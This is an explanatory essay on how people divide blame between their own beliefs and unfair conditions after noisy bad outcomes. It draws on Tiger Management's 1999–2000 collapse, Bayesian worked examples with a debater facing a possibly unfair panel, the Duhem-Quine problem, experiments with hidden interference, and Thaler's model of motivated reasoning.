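# Motivated reasoning about bad results: how people learn from noisy outcomes and when they blame unfair conditions instead of their own beliefs

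## What does it mean to explain away a bad result?

To explain away a bad result is to attribute it to a cause that doesn't require changing one's beliefs. A student who fails an exam can conclude that she knew less than she thought, that the questions happened to fall on her weak topics, or that the exam was unfair. Only the first conclusion requires her to change her mind about how much she knew. Psychologists have studied how people choose among such explanations since the 1940s, and economists and political scientists later studied the same question in investors and voters. These researchers worry that people choose an explanation partly because they would like it to be true. The subject is hard because the explanation people like is sometimes correct.

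The end of Tiger Management, one of the best-known hedge funds of the 1990s, has elements of all three explanations. Julian Robertson and a partner started the firm in 1980. It bought stocks that looked cheap relative to the companies' earnings and bet against stocks that looked poor. By 1998 it managed $21 billion. Over the next 18 months, losses and withdrawals cut that to $6 billion, according to Fortune's obituary of Robertson (2022). On March 30, 2000, he told his investors that he was closing the funds. "In a rational environment, this strategy functions well," he wrote in the letter that Tiger Management (2000) released that day. He blamed an "irrational market" and investors' enthusiasm for internet shares.

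Robertson blamed the conditions, meaning everything outside a person that affects the result, such as the market, the rules, the referee or teammates. He could instead have blamed his own model, meaning the beliefs he had acted on. A person's model includes beliefs about their own ability as well as about a plan or theory.

He had a good case. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that the Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales quadrupled in about two years up to March 2000, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year. He was also unlucky, since Tiger announced its liquidation just as these prices began to fall. If they had started falling six months earlier, the firm might have survived.

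But other professionals faced the same market. George Soros's firm raised the share of technology stocks in its portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter of 1999. Hedge funds as a group tended to cut their holdings of individual technology stocks before those stocks collapsed, and Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew the prices were too high but held the stocks to profit from the rise. So Robertson may have been right about what the companies were worth and wrong about how long other people would overpay, or how long his own clients would wait. Karchmer (2000), in *Tiger Management closes*, a CNN report of the same day, traced the start of the firm's decline to a $2 billion loss on a bet against the yen. The craze for internet shares does not explain that loss, and Robertson does not mention it in his letter.

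### What one result can teach

Tiger's collapse was a noisy outcome, meaning a result that depends partly on chance. One observation of such a result cannot show what caused it, but people can still learn from it, and probability theory determines how much they can learn.

Suppose an investor is unsure about one thing only, whether her method of picking stocks is sound. A sound method beats the market in 60% of years and an unsound one in 40%. She starts out 75% confident that hers is sound, which makes the odds 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

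odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. A losing year has a 40% chance with a sound method and a 60% chance with an unsound one, so the ratio is 2/3. Her odds that the method is sound fall from 3:1 to 2:1, and her confidence falls from 75% to about 67%. The new figure is the Bayesian benchmark, the belief that follows from her prior beliefs and the evidence by the rules of probability. It already allows for bad luck, because the calculation includes the 40% chance that a sound method loses in a given year. She would be wrong either to drop the method after one bad year or to treat that year as no evidence at all.

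A winning year multiplies her odds by 3/2, so a win and a loss cancel out. After five wins and five losses she should be back at 3 to 1. If she counts every win in full and puts every loss down to luck, she ends at about 23 to 1, or 96% confident, with a record no better than chance. This is an extreme case of asymmetric updating, changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news. Each excuse would sound reasonable on its own, since any one loss could have been bad luck, so the error shows only when her excuses are considered together.

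### Why two unknowns leave room for choice

The investor's calculation was easy because she knew how often sound and unsound methods lose, which Robertson did not know. In a market gripped by a craze, sound methods might lose as often as unsound ones, or more often. If they lose equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a losing year is no evidence about the method. How much an investor should learn about her method from a losing year therefore depends on what she believes about the market, and that same year may be much of her evidence about the market.

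Explaining a bad result is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them both. The result could come from a bad method in a normal market, a good method in an abnormal one, or something in between. The assumption that the market was normal is an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption needed to derive a prediction from a belief. When the prediction fails, a person can blame that assumption instead of the belief. Someone who assigns prior probabilities to both unknowns can use Bayes' rule to divide the blame, but two people with different priors can divide it differently without either making a mistake.

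People can also explain away a bad result as bad luck. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied experts whose conditional forecasts had failed. They tended to accept that history had nearly gone the other way when this protected their forecast, a defence he calls "I was almost right". The tendency was strongest among experts with a marked preference for simplicity and firm conclusions.

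### The terms

An attribution is a judgment about what caused a result. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) describes the best-known pattern in such judgments: people tend to attribute good outcomes to something in themselves, such as skill or effort, and bad outcomes to something outside, such as luck or other people. For example, workers may credit a promotion to their hard work but blame an unfair boss when they are refused one. Some bosses are unfair, so the pattern is a bias, or self-serving attribution in the strict sense, only when the credit or blame goes beyond what the evidence supports.

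Robertson seems to take a little too much credit for good results in his letter. He wrote that $8.8 million "had grown to $21 billion". At the 31.7% yearly return he reported, $8.8 million would become a little over $1 billion in eighteen years. Most of the rest must have been new money from clients.

Motivated reasoning is a broader term than self-serving attribution. It covers any reasoning in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The conclusion can be about something other than the person, such as a political party or the safety of coffee. Motivated reasoning can lead to self-serving attribution, which can also have other causes. Three related ideas are easy to confuse with either term.

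Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for a hypothesis one already has in mind, whether or not one likes it. Since most people expect to do well, it usually has the same effect as a wish to think well of oneself. But it would lead someone who expects to fail to take failure as proof that he was right, while the wish to think well of himself would lead him to look for an excuse. Shepperd and colleagues report that people with negative expectations are less inclined to make self-serving attributions and sometimes reverse them, so expectation probably explains some of what people put down to wishes. It may not explain all of it, because people with a generally poor opinion of themselves mostly show a weaker form of the self-serving pattern and not its opposite.

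Overconfidence is a higher opinion of one's ability or judgment than the facts warrant, however the person came to hold it. A beginner who wins his first three bets may become overconfident without any wish to think well of himself, and his confidence will fall if he gives his later losses their proper weight. Asymmetric updating is the error of giving bad results less weight than good ones, and it can keep someone overconfident through a long run of losses.

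A speaker need not believe an excuse made only to impress others. Robertson was writing to clients, so his letter is evidence of what he told them and only indirectly of what he thought. Psychologists try to separate what people say from what they believe by comparing public with private answers. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they believed their answers were private than when they expected the whole group to see them. If people claimed credit only for show, one would expect the opposite, though the experimenter sees even the private answers. People also make excuses with no audience at all. The forum essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone playing a computer game alone at ten in the evening, who decides that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour less sleep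 hardly matters.

### Heider's two conditions and Kunda's account

The study of attribution goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who described attribution as connecting an event to a source. Crandall, Silvia and colleagues (2007) reconstruct his view from his books and notebooks in *Balance Theory, Unit Relations, and Attribution*. Heider thought that people want to see a person as consistently good or consistently bad. When a friend is rude, we infer that she did not mean it, and so avoid attributing the rudeness to her. People who like themselves have the same reason to avoid attributing a failure to themselves.

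In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Heider wrote that a cause is acceptable only if it fits the person's wishes and could plausibly have produced the result. A chess player who loses can plausibly blame a headache, but not the wind.

In the 1970s critics argued that people in every experiment that seemed to show self-serving attribution could simply have been reasoning from what they already believed, without any wish to protect themselves. A student who has always done well, for example, has some grounds to suspect the exam after a bad grade. The psychologist Ziva Kunda took up the dispute in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which gave the account that later research mostly starts from. She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. In her account, people with a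 directional goal still try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence to support it.

The bias enters when people search for evidence. A person who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and may construct a theory of why someone with her character is bound to succeed. Each piece of evidence may be true, but she does not notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, and that she would have consulted a different part if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier work on self-serving attribution.

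In one of the studies she reviews, experimenters led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was the useful trait, and others to believe that introversion was. Extraverts and introverts both shifted their self-descriptions toward the trait they had reason to want, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In related experiments, people led to see introversion as desirable remembered more times when they had acted introverted, and remembered them faster. Another study gave participants a report on caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion rated the methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones. In all of these studies, people's judgments shifted toward what they wanted to believe, but what they already knew limited the shift.

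Kunda acknowledged that most of her evidence for a biased search of memory was indirect, and she called the case "by no means ironclad". People might list flattering memories to look good, and many of the studies compared groups who differed in their prior beliefs as well as their wishes. She also could not tell how much a wish affects reasoning after it has prompted a question. Someone who asks himself "Was the exam unfair?" will tend to think of ways in which it was, because people generally look for instances that fit the hypothesis they are testing. The wish might affect only which question he asks, with ordinary confirmation bias explaining his answer. Kunda judged that wishes do affect conclusions, but she left open how.

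### Where the bias has room, and why blame alone does not prove it

Heider and Kunda both hold that the facts limit how far a wish can sway a judgment, and that looser facts limit it less. One experiment that Kunda cites supports this for people's opinions of themselves. People were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that can mean many things than on traits with a clear meaning. They can take "sensitivity", for instance, to mean whatever kind of sensitivity they have. The tendency to rate themselves above average shrank when the experimenters supplied a specific definition.

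Noisy outcomes with two possible causes are similarly open to interpretation. A person can blame an unfair market or a biased referee and satisfy both of Heider's conditions, because that explanation is welcome and could well be true. Tiger could easily blame the internet for the losses on its cheap stocks, but hardly for its loss on the yen.

The same looseness makes the bias hard to detect from outside. Robertson said that the market was irrational, and by the usual measures of value it was. A man protecting his reputation would have written much the same letter as one who had weighed the evidence fairly. But Robertson also wrote that he had no advantage in predicting the turn and that he did not understand the market, which someone only looking for excuses would not write. Some forecasts do fail narrowly, and Tetlock ends by considering how differently one can judge an expert who insists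 that he was almost right.

Even careful writers can be too quick to conclude that a person didn't cause a bad result. Shepperd and colleagues imagine a boy who asks a girl for a date and is turned down. He washes and tries again, then gets a haircut and brings flowers, but she still refuses. They write that he may then reasonably conclude that the problem is not with him. His attempts rule out the haircut as the cause, but he and the girl were both present every time, so further refusals from her can't show whether the problem lies with him or with her.

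Telling bias from a fair inference therefore requires a comparison. Kunda argued that studies of persuasion must show either the same message to people with opposite wishes or messages with opposite conclusions to people with the same wish. If people with different wishes judge the same evidence differently, their wishes may be the cause. But the cause could also be a difference in prior beliefs, since people who want different things have often had different experiences.

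## When is it reasonable to blame the conditions?

Even a person with no wish to protect herself would blame the conditions for some of her bad results. She can calculate how much to blame them if she can estimate beforehand how likely they are to be unfair and how often she would fail if they were.

### One loss and two possible causes

Suppose a debater loses a round in a tournament where the same panel judges every round. Before the round, she was 70% confident that her way of arguing was good and 80% confident that the panel was fair, and she saw no connection between the two. The probability that both were true was therefore 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and she could work out the other combinations in the same way. She also had a rough idea of how often she would lose in each case.

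| Case | Probability before | Probability of a loss | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good method, fair panel | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Good method, unfair panel | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.098 | 0.214 |
| Bad method, fair panel | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.314 |
| Bad method, unfair panel | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.105 |

For each case, she multiplies the probability she started with by the probability of a loss, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.458, to get the last column. Her confidence in her method, the sum of the top two rows, has fallen from 0.70 to 0.58. Her suspicion that the panel is unfair, the sum of the second and fourth rows, has risen from 0.20 to 0.32.

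An unbiased person therefore blames both the conditions and their own beliefs. If the debater says after losing that she trusts the judges less, she is being reasonable, and the remark doesn't show that she is protecting her pride. She makes a mistake only if her suspicion of the judges rises by more than the result justifies, or her confidence in herself falls by less.

If she keeps losing to the same panel, the figures move as follows.

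| Losses in a row | Method is good | Panel is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The first loss lowers her confidence in her method by 12 points, while the sixth to tenth losses together lower it by only about 6. This pattern follows from the probabilities, though from outside it looks like stubbornness. Before a fair panel, a bad method loses twice as often as a good one, so a loss is strong evidence about the method. Before an unfair panel, a bad method loses 80% of the time and a good one 70%, so a loss is hardly any evidence, and by the sixth loss she thinks the panel is probably unfair.

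### Duhem's problem and Strevens's formula

Philosophers of science recognized this problem long before psychologists studied it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Her prediction depends on other hypotheses about her instruments and everything else that could affect the reading. If the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem was writing only about physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, from geography to logic. The combined claim became known as the Duhem-Quine thesis.

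Some philosophers drew the radical conclusion that if evidence can't decide between theories, social pressures must. Imre Lakatos used the same premise about evidence to explain why scientists often keep a theory for a long time despite contrary evidence. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, and scientists change the belt to save the core.

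Probability theory offers a less drastic answer, which is to divide the blame in proportion. The psychologist Samuel Gershman reviews this answer and applies it to everyday thinking in Gershman (2018), *How to never be wrong*. He relies on a formula that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2001. Let h be the central belief, a the auxiliary hypothesis and d the failed prediction. Then

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

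Here P(h) is the confidence in the central belief h before the failure, and P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary hypothesis a is true if h is true. Strevens assumes that the failure affects h only by proving that h and a are not both true. Before the failure, the probability that both were true was P(a|h) × P(h). Removing that case leaves the probability in the denominator. The numerator is the part of that remainder in which h is true and a is false.

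A firm belief easily survives a failed prediction only when one of the assumptions behind the prediction was much less secure. Someone might be 90% confident of a hypothesis and 50% confident of an assumption about the test conditions, and think the two are unrelated. If the failure shows that they can't both be true, her confidence in the hypothesis drops only to 82%, while her confidence in the assumption drops to 9%. If she had been 90% confident of each, both would drop to 47%.

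The debater needs the full table instead of this short formula, because her defeat rules out none of the four cases. Even a good debater before a fair panel loses three rounds in ten.

### Gershman's argument

Psychologists often treat resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in reasoning, and many explain it by motives. Gershman argues that a strong prior belief produces the same resistance without any motive, as critics of the research on self-serving attribution argued in the 1970s. He does not deny that motivated reasoning exists, but he argues that a person's refusal to give up a belief after a failure does not by itself show that she reasoned badly.

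Strevens's formula works only if the failure was practically certain given that the central belief (h) is true and the auxiliary (a) is false. A weaker excuse, one that makes the failure merely possible, protects the central belief less. For the person who is 90% confident of h and 50% confident of a, if the failure had only a 50% chance with h true and a false, and everything else stayed the same, confidence in h would fall to 69% instead of 82%.

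Gershman shows that the condition holds when people assume that only a few possible explanations have much probability (sparsity) and that each one predicts its results almost without exception (determinism). He finds some evidence that people think this way. When researchers asked participants to invent concepts for numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as "prime numbers", 83% of the concepts covered a fifth of the range or less. In another study, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. The evidence for determinism is somewhat better, since one set of experiments Gershman cites supported it but not sparsity.

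However, determinism is a poor assumption for noisy outcomes. A gambler who believes that every loss must have a definite cause will find one, perhaps a careless dealer, and under Bayes' rule he should then keep his faith in his system. By Gershman's argument, he has updated correctly, but he is still mistaken because he started with a false belief about how dice work.

Gershman's best illustration comes from the history of astronomy. The orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravitation. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unknown planet could explain the discrepancy, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Le Verrier had saved Newton's theory by blaming the auxiliary assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported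 seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit exactly without an extra planet.

Le Verrier used the same kind of reasoning to predict Neptune, which astronomers found, and Vulcan, which they did not. If anything, he had more reason to propose Vulcan, since the method had already worked once. Both times, he defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet and saying where to look for it, so other people could check whether he was right.

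Gershman grants that motives could explain much of the behaviour he discusses and calls it an open question whether people are rational in the way his argument allows. To settle it, researchers would have to establish people's prior beliefs, and what they expect from each possible cause, before showing them the result. They could measure both, or set them by inventing a world and telling participants how it works.

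### Experiments with a hidden culprit

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants. People played prospectors who chose between two mines on each turn and received either gold or worthless rocks. Each mine had its own fixed rate of gold. The experimenters told participants that in some territories a bandit sometimes swapped the gold for rocks, and in others a tycoon sometimes replaced rocks with gold. Participants knew which territory they were in but not whether anyone had interfered on a given turn.

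In bandit territory, gold can only have come from the mine, but rocks may have been left by the bandit, so an unbiased learner should learn more from gold than from rocks. In tycoon territory, where the tycoon may have left the gold, she should learn more from rocks. Participants showed both patterns. They also learned less from a result when they believed that someone had interfered, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, but they still learned something. This was roughly the right response, since they could not be sure about the interference. The pattern appeared whether or not participants knew how often the bandit or tycoon stepped in.

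In a later version of the task, which 31 people played in a brain scanner, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues (2021) told participants that the bandit or tycoon would interfere on 30% of turns (*Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*). The better mine in each pair gave gold 70% of the time when no one interfered. Suppose a player in bandit territory already believes this about her mine and then digs up rocks. The bandit produces rocks on 30% of turns, and the mine produces them on another 21% (30% of the remaining 70%). The benchmark probability that the mine was responsible for the rocks is therefore 21/51, or about 41%, whereas for gold it is 100% because the bandit produces only rocks.

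The model that Dorfman and her co-authors used puts this probability into a standard learning rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate) × probability that the mine caused the result

A player who thinks the mine gives gold 70% of the time would lower her estimate to 56% after getting rocks if there were no bandit around, but only to 64% if there were one. These figures count gold as 1 and rocks as 0, and use a learning rate of 0.2 chosen for illustration. A player who started with a lower opinion of the mine should blame the bandit less. If she believed the mine gave gold only 30% of the time, she should put the probability that it was responsible for the rocks at 62%.

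The researchers compared this model with one that fitted separate learning rates to gold and rocks in each territory, without explaining why the rates differed. They estimated the probability that each model was the most common one in the population the players came from. It was 0.82 for the version of the Bayesian model that used players' own average judgments about interference, 0.17 for a version that used the stated 30%, and 0.001 for the model with separate rates. People seem to have reasoned correctly from their own estimate of how often they were being cheated or helped, and not always from the figure they had heard.

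These experiments are good evidence that people can blame the conditions in the right proportion, but weaker evidence that they usually do. The experimenters told the players that a bandit existed, whereas the debater doesn't know whether her panel is unfair at all. The players also had no long-held opinion of a yellow or green mine to defend. Even so, Gershman reports that players in the 2019 study showed an overall optimism bias on top of the pattern the model predicted. The possibility of hidden interference explained how their learning changed between territories, but not all of their preference for good news.

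Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a version of the game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. A robber took gold, a millionaire added it, and a sheriff shuffled gold and rocks at random. After each turn, players said whether they thought someone had interfered. Players of all ages gave sensible answers, blaming the robber mostly for rocks and crediting the millionaire mostly for gold. But the children, aged 7 to 12, did not use those answers when they chose where to dig next. Their choices best fitted a model that updated its estimate of a mine by the same rule after every result, whoever might have caused it. Adults' choices fitted a Bayesian model that used their own stated judgments. Adolescents' choices fitted a looser Bayesian model, in which learning reflected how each territory worked but depended less on those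 judgments.

Each age group had about thirty people, so the boundaries between ages are rough, but the difference between what children said and how they used it is still informative. A child could say "the robber did it" and think less of the mine anyway, so a spoken excuse is poor evidence of how much someone has learned from a failure. Children also gave hidden characters more of the credit for good results than older players did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were born making excuses for themselves.

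### Does belief change follow Bayes' rule at all?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the Bayesian approach misunderstands what belief change is for. *Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) argues that people have a "psychological immune system" that adjusts beliefs to protect their sense of self. On his account, evidence against a belief people identify with is painful, and they change their beliefs to stop the pain. If he is right, a debater who blames the judges may arrive at the figure Bayes' rule gives, but only by coincidence.

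A list of human errors would not prove that people fail to follow Bayes' rule, because a defender of Bayes can always blame an error on tiredness or distraction. Mandelbaum therefore looks for cases in which people break the rule when their minds are working properly. In one group of studies, researchers asked people whether risk-takers make better firefighters, a question on which most had no opinion. Participants formed a theory, in some cases only by imagining why it might be true, and kept it after seeing invented data that supported the opposite conclusion.

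Mandelbaum's most important case is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read a supposedly suppressed article reporting that scholars had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the son of God. Christians who rejected the article kept their faith unchanged, but those who said they believed it came away with stronger faith. Mandelbaum considers the objection that a believer might think, "People would only try to fool me if it were true." He answers that this would explain stronger faith in someone who thought the article was a fraud, but the people whose faith grew had accepted it. He argues that no set of prior beliefs lets someone accept evidence against a claim and become more confident in it.

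The logic is sound if those participants took the article as evidence against their faith. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, doubts that they did, and doubts the result itself. He counts only twelve believers who said they accepted the article, all from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey, and finds no meaningful replication. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found it on none of them. In a famous study of the death penalty, supporters and opponents both became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. Later researchers could reproduce that result when they asked people afterwards how their views had changed, but not when they measured those views before and after.

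Haydar explains the remaining cases by arguing that nobody can weigh everything she knows, so a realistic Bayesian updates on a sample of her evidence. He assumes that evidence that has been useful before appears in the sample more often. Someone who has just built a theory about firefighters will therefore keep drawing on her reasons for it, and new data will take time to enter the sample. Similarly, a believer may sincerely say that she accepts an article but not draw on it when she next thinks about her faith.

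Haydar concedes that no Bayesian process could itself turn accepted counter-evidence into support, so he puts the fault in the selection of evidence. Kunda also thought that wishes have their effect through the search for evidence, but in Haydar's account past usefulness steers that search, whereas in Kunda's a wish can. Haydar admits that researchers do not yet understand well what determines which evidence gets into the sample. Until they do, his account can fit almost any pattern of stubbornness, which is also the usual complaint against the Bayesians.

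Mandelbaum's theory has a similar weakness. It holds that the psychological immune system reacts only when someone challenges a belief that matters to a person's sense of self, and few people's beliefs about firefighters matter in that way. On Haydar's reading, people keep such minor beliefs because correcting them is not worth the discomfort of having been wrong. But then the theory predicts that people will resist changing both very important and trivial beliefs, and it doesn't explain why they so often change their minds about both.

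People also make up excuses when they have very little to protect. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated and extended an old study by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read a sketch of a student called Tom W. that described him as cold, orderly and fond of science fiction. The sketch came with a warning that the psychological tests behind it might not be valid. Participants guessed what Tom went on to study, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children. Only 8% explained the surprise by doubting the sketch. Three-quarters invented a further fact, for example that Tom had a hard childhood and wanted to help others.

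Doubt about the original report was more common with two new stories, at 42% for the one about social life and 60% for the one about physical events. Across all three stories, the figure was 37% among 119 participants. Participants had nothing at stake except a guess they had made a few minutes earlier, so people can feel an urge to save a first impression with an extra assumption even when nothing threatens their sense of self. Some of those assumptions may have been good, since cold and orderly people do sometimes become teachers.

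Mandelbaum has not shown on this evidence that protecting the self is the basic rule of belief change, and his critics have not shown that people follow Bayes' rule outside games with stated odds. The dispute matters less than it seems for judging an excuse, because we can check whether an excuse is reasonable without knowing how the person arrived at it.

### Telling a fair excuse from a bad one

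Philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis *ad hoc* when someone introduces it only to rescue a theory. Gershman's account treats such hypotheses like any others. It judges an excuse only by how probable it was before the failure and how likely it makes the failure. So one can't dismiss an excuse merely because it is convenient or came after the event. Le Verrier, for example, proposed Neptune only because Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers then found the planet.

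How reasonable an excuse is depends partly on how probable it was before the event. The debater might have good grounds for her 20% suspicion of the panel, such as a judge who coaches a rival school. If she had no such grounds, and only one in fifty past panels had been unfair, her starting suspicion should be 2%. Five straight losses should then reduce her confidence in her method to 14% instead of 39%, and raise her suspicion only to 15%. If she first thinks of the 20% figure after her fifth loss, she has used the losses twice, once to choose the starting figure and once to update it. The same is true of a voter who first considers election fraud on the night his party loses.

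An excuse becomes less probable when it needs further excuses to support it. If an explanation requires three independent assumptions and each has an even chance of being true, all three are true only one time in eight. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they claim that the missing people emigrated, they must explain why immigration records don't show it, and if they say the records were falsified, they must explain why someone falsified them. Poth and Dolega (2022) argue in *Bayesian Belief Protection* that any single step like this can be rational for someone with certain background beliefs. In their view, conspiracy theories are irrational because, in the long run, the believer's network of assumptions never settles into one that the evidence confirms.

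Prior probabilities don't help much if nobody agrees on them. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that the Bayesian calculation does not solve Duhem's problem at all. She points out that scientists regularly find out which assumption was at fault by testing the auxiliary hypothesis separately. In the 1920s, for example, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on particles that atoms give off under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing flashes on a screen, but Rutherford's did not. Each side could have kept blaming the other's eyesight, but Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested Pettersson's assistants by having them watch the screen when no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at the same rate as before.

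A Bayesian can accept Mayo's advice, because the debater's own figures show how much a separate test is worth. Before the tournament, news about the panel would not have changed her opinion of her method. After five losses, an inquiry that clears the judges should lower her confidence in her method from 39% to 7%, while one that finds them biased should raise it to 54%. Even a true excuse would not bring her back to the 70% she began with, because a bad method loses slightly more often than a good one even before a biased panel. Someone who blames the judges but doesn't want them investigated is giving up the evidence that could help her most.

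The debater must apply the same reasoning when she wins. If she wins her first round, her confidence in her method should rise from 70% to 80%, and her suspicion that the panel is unfair should fall from 20% to 10%. After one loss and one win, in either order, the figures are 69% and 18%, close to where she began. An unfair panel makes a win less likely, so a win is evidence that the panel is fair. She would therefore be mistaken to treat the loss as proof of bias and the win as proof that her talent overcame that bias.

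Conditions can help as well as hurt. Robertson blamed an irrational market for Tiger's last two years, and by the same standard he should have asked how much of the firm's earlier success came from a market that suited it. People in the gold-mine experiments did make this kind of correction, discounting their gold when they knew a tycoon might have left it there.

A person can apply the same standard to wins and losses and still give them different weight. A prospector in bandit territory should learn more from gold than from rocks, because the bandit may have left the rocks. An observer who did not know about the bandit would wrongly call her biased. If she moved to tycoon territory, where the tycoon may have left the gold, and still learned more from gold, the observer would be right to call her biased.

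## How can a wish distort the division of blame?

So far the debater has had no stake in the answer. Now suppose she wants her way of arguing to be good. Economists have described several ways this wish could enter her calculation, and the simplest is to add one term to Bayes' rule.

### Thaler's formula

The economist Michael Thaler set out this version in *The Fake News Effect* (2022). He uses log-odds, the logarithms of odds, because adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds themselves:

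log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m(true) − m(false))

The first two terms on the right are the prior belief and the evidence, which a motivated person counts just as an unbiased person would. The third term is the wish. Thaler calls m the motive, which measures how attractive a person finds an answer, so m(true) − m(false) is how much more she wants the belief to be true than false. Her susceptibility, φ (phi), is how far that attraction sways her, and it can be zero or positive.

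If φ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule however much she cares about the answer. The term is also zero if she finds both answers equally attractive. From one judgment, an observer can work out only the product of φ and the difference in motives, and so can't tell which of the two is zero. In *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Thaler got around this by comparing two topics. When people judged news about their own performance, the term was positive for men and close to zero for women. On political questions, it was positive and similar in size for both. This suggests that the women were as susceptible to motivated reasoning as the men but cared less about outperforming others.

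### The debater's wish

Suppose the debater's wish doubles the odds that her method is good every time she loses. The third term in the formula is then the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Her log-odds before the first round are 0.85, which corresponds to 70% confidence. The loss subtracts 0.52, which would leave an unbiased person at 58%. The wish adds 0.69 and brings her to 73%, so she is more confident than she was before losing.

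She can get the same result from the four cases by doubling the two products in which her method is good, then dividing by the new sum. This also gives her new suspicion of the panel, 34%. If the wish distorts her update again at each loss, the figures change as follows.

| Losses in a row | Method is good, unbiased | Method is good, with the wish | Panel is unfair, unbiased | Panel is unfair, with the wish |
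|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The debater's wish concerns only herself, not the judges, yet after five losses it leaves her far too sure that the panel is unfair. Five losses are harder to explain if her method was good than if it was bad. Someone certain that it was good should by then be 95% sure that the panel was unfair, while someone certain that it was bad should be only 51% sure. An unbiased person's suspicion lies between these figures, and is higher the more she still trusts her method. The wish makes the debater trust hers almost completely, so her suspicion ends up close to 95%. She reasons correctly from that misplaced trust, which may be why such an excuse can feel like a plain inference to the person who makes it.

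A much weaker wish can have a similar effect if it lasts. If the wish multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, her confidence would fall at first, from 70% to 57% after three losses. But once she suspects the panel, each further loss is weaker evidence against her method, while the wish stays just as strong. Her confidence would start to rise at the fourth loss and be back above 70% after the eighth.

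These results depend on the wish distorting beliefs again at every loss. Thaler notes that another economist, Guy Mayraz, puts the wish into the prior belief instead, so it distorts beliefs only once. The two versions give the same figures after one loss. After five losses, a single doubling leaves the debater 57% confident in her method and 76% sure that the panel is unfair. Both figures are still too high but much closer to the benchmark. To tell the versions apart, a researcher would have to follow people through a series of results or ask for their beliefs before the first one.

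### Other routes to the same excuse

A person can also give bad news less weight than it deserves. In log-odds, this means multiplying the evidence term by a number below 1 whenever the news is bad. A debater who counts her first loss at half weight falls from 70% to 64% instead of 58%. If she ignores every loss, she stays at 70%, but the wish in Thaler's formula can push her above 70%. So if people become more confident after bad news about themselves, underweighting alone can't be the cause.

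People can also protect a belief by distrusting the source of the bad news. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) describes a researcher who is criticised in a seminar and then looks for reasons why the critic has poor taste or a stake in a rival theory. Suppose a coach who is right 80% of the time tells the debater that her method is bad. Her confidence in the method should fall from 70% to 37%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is guessing, it should fall only to 56%.

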